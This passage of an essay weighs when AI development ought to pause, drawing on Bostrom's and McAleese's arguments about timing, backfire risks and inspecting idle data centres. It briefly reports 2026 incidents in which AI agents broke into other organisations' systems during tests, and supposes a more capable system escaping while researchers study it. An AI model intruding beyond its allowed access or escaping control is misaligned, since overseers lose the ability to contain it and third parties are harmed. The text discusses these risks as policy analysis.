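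The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests, also count against hurrying to build the system and pausing afterwards. In Bostrom's models, AI's own risk arises at launch, so a finished system that nobody has launched adds none. But a system much more capable than those agents might escape while researchers were studying it, before the pause had done any good. The plan also requires developers to stop when the system is nearly ready to sell, and Bostrom says the leading company's advantage may be only a few months.

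Pausing earlier has its own dangers. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing went wrong, people might be less willing to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He and McAleese worry that computers would keep improving during the pause. Once it ended, progress could be sudden, and many more groups might have the money to build dangerous systems.

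Some of these problems come from bad design, so they don't justify a developer in rejecting every delay. A government could apply the delay to its military, for example. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Improvements in computers would be harder to address. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress as well, which would keep the number of possible developers small while safety research continued, but chip makers have strong reasons to resist.
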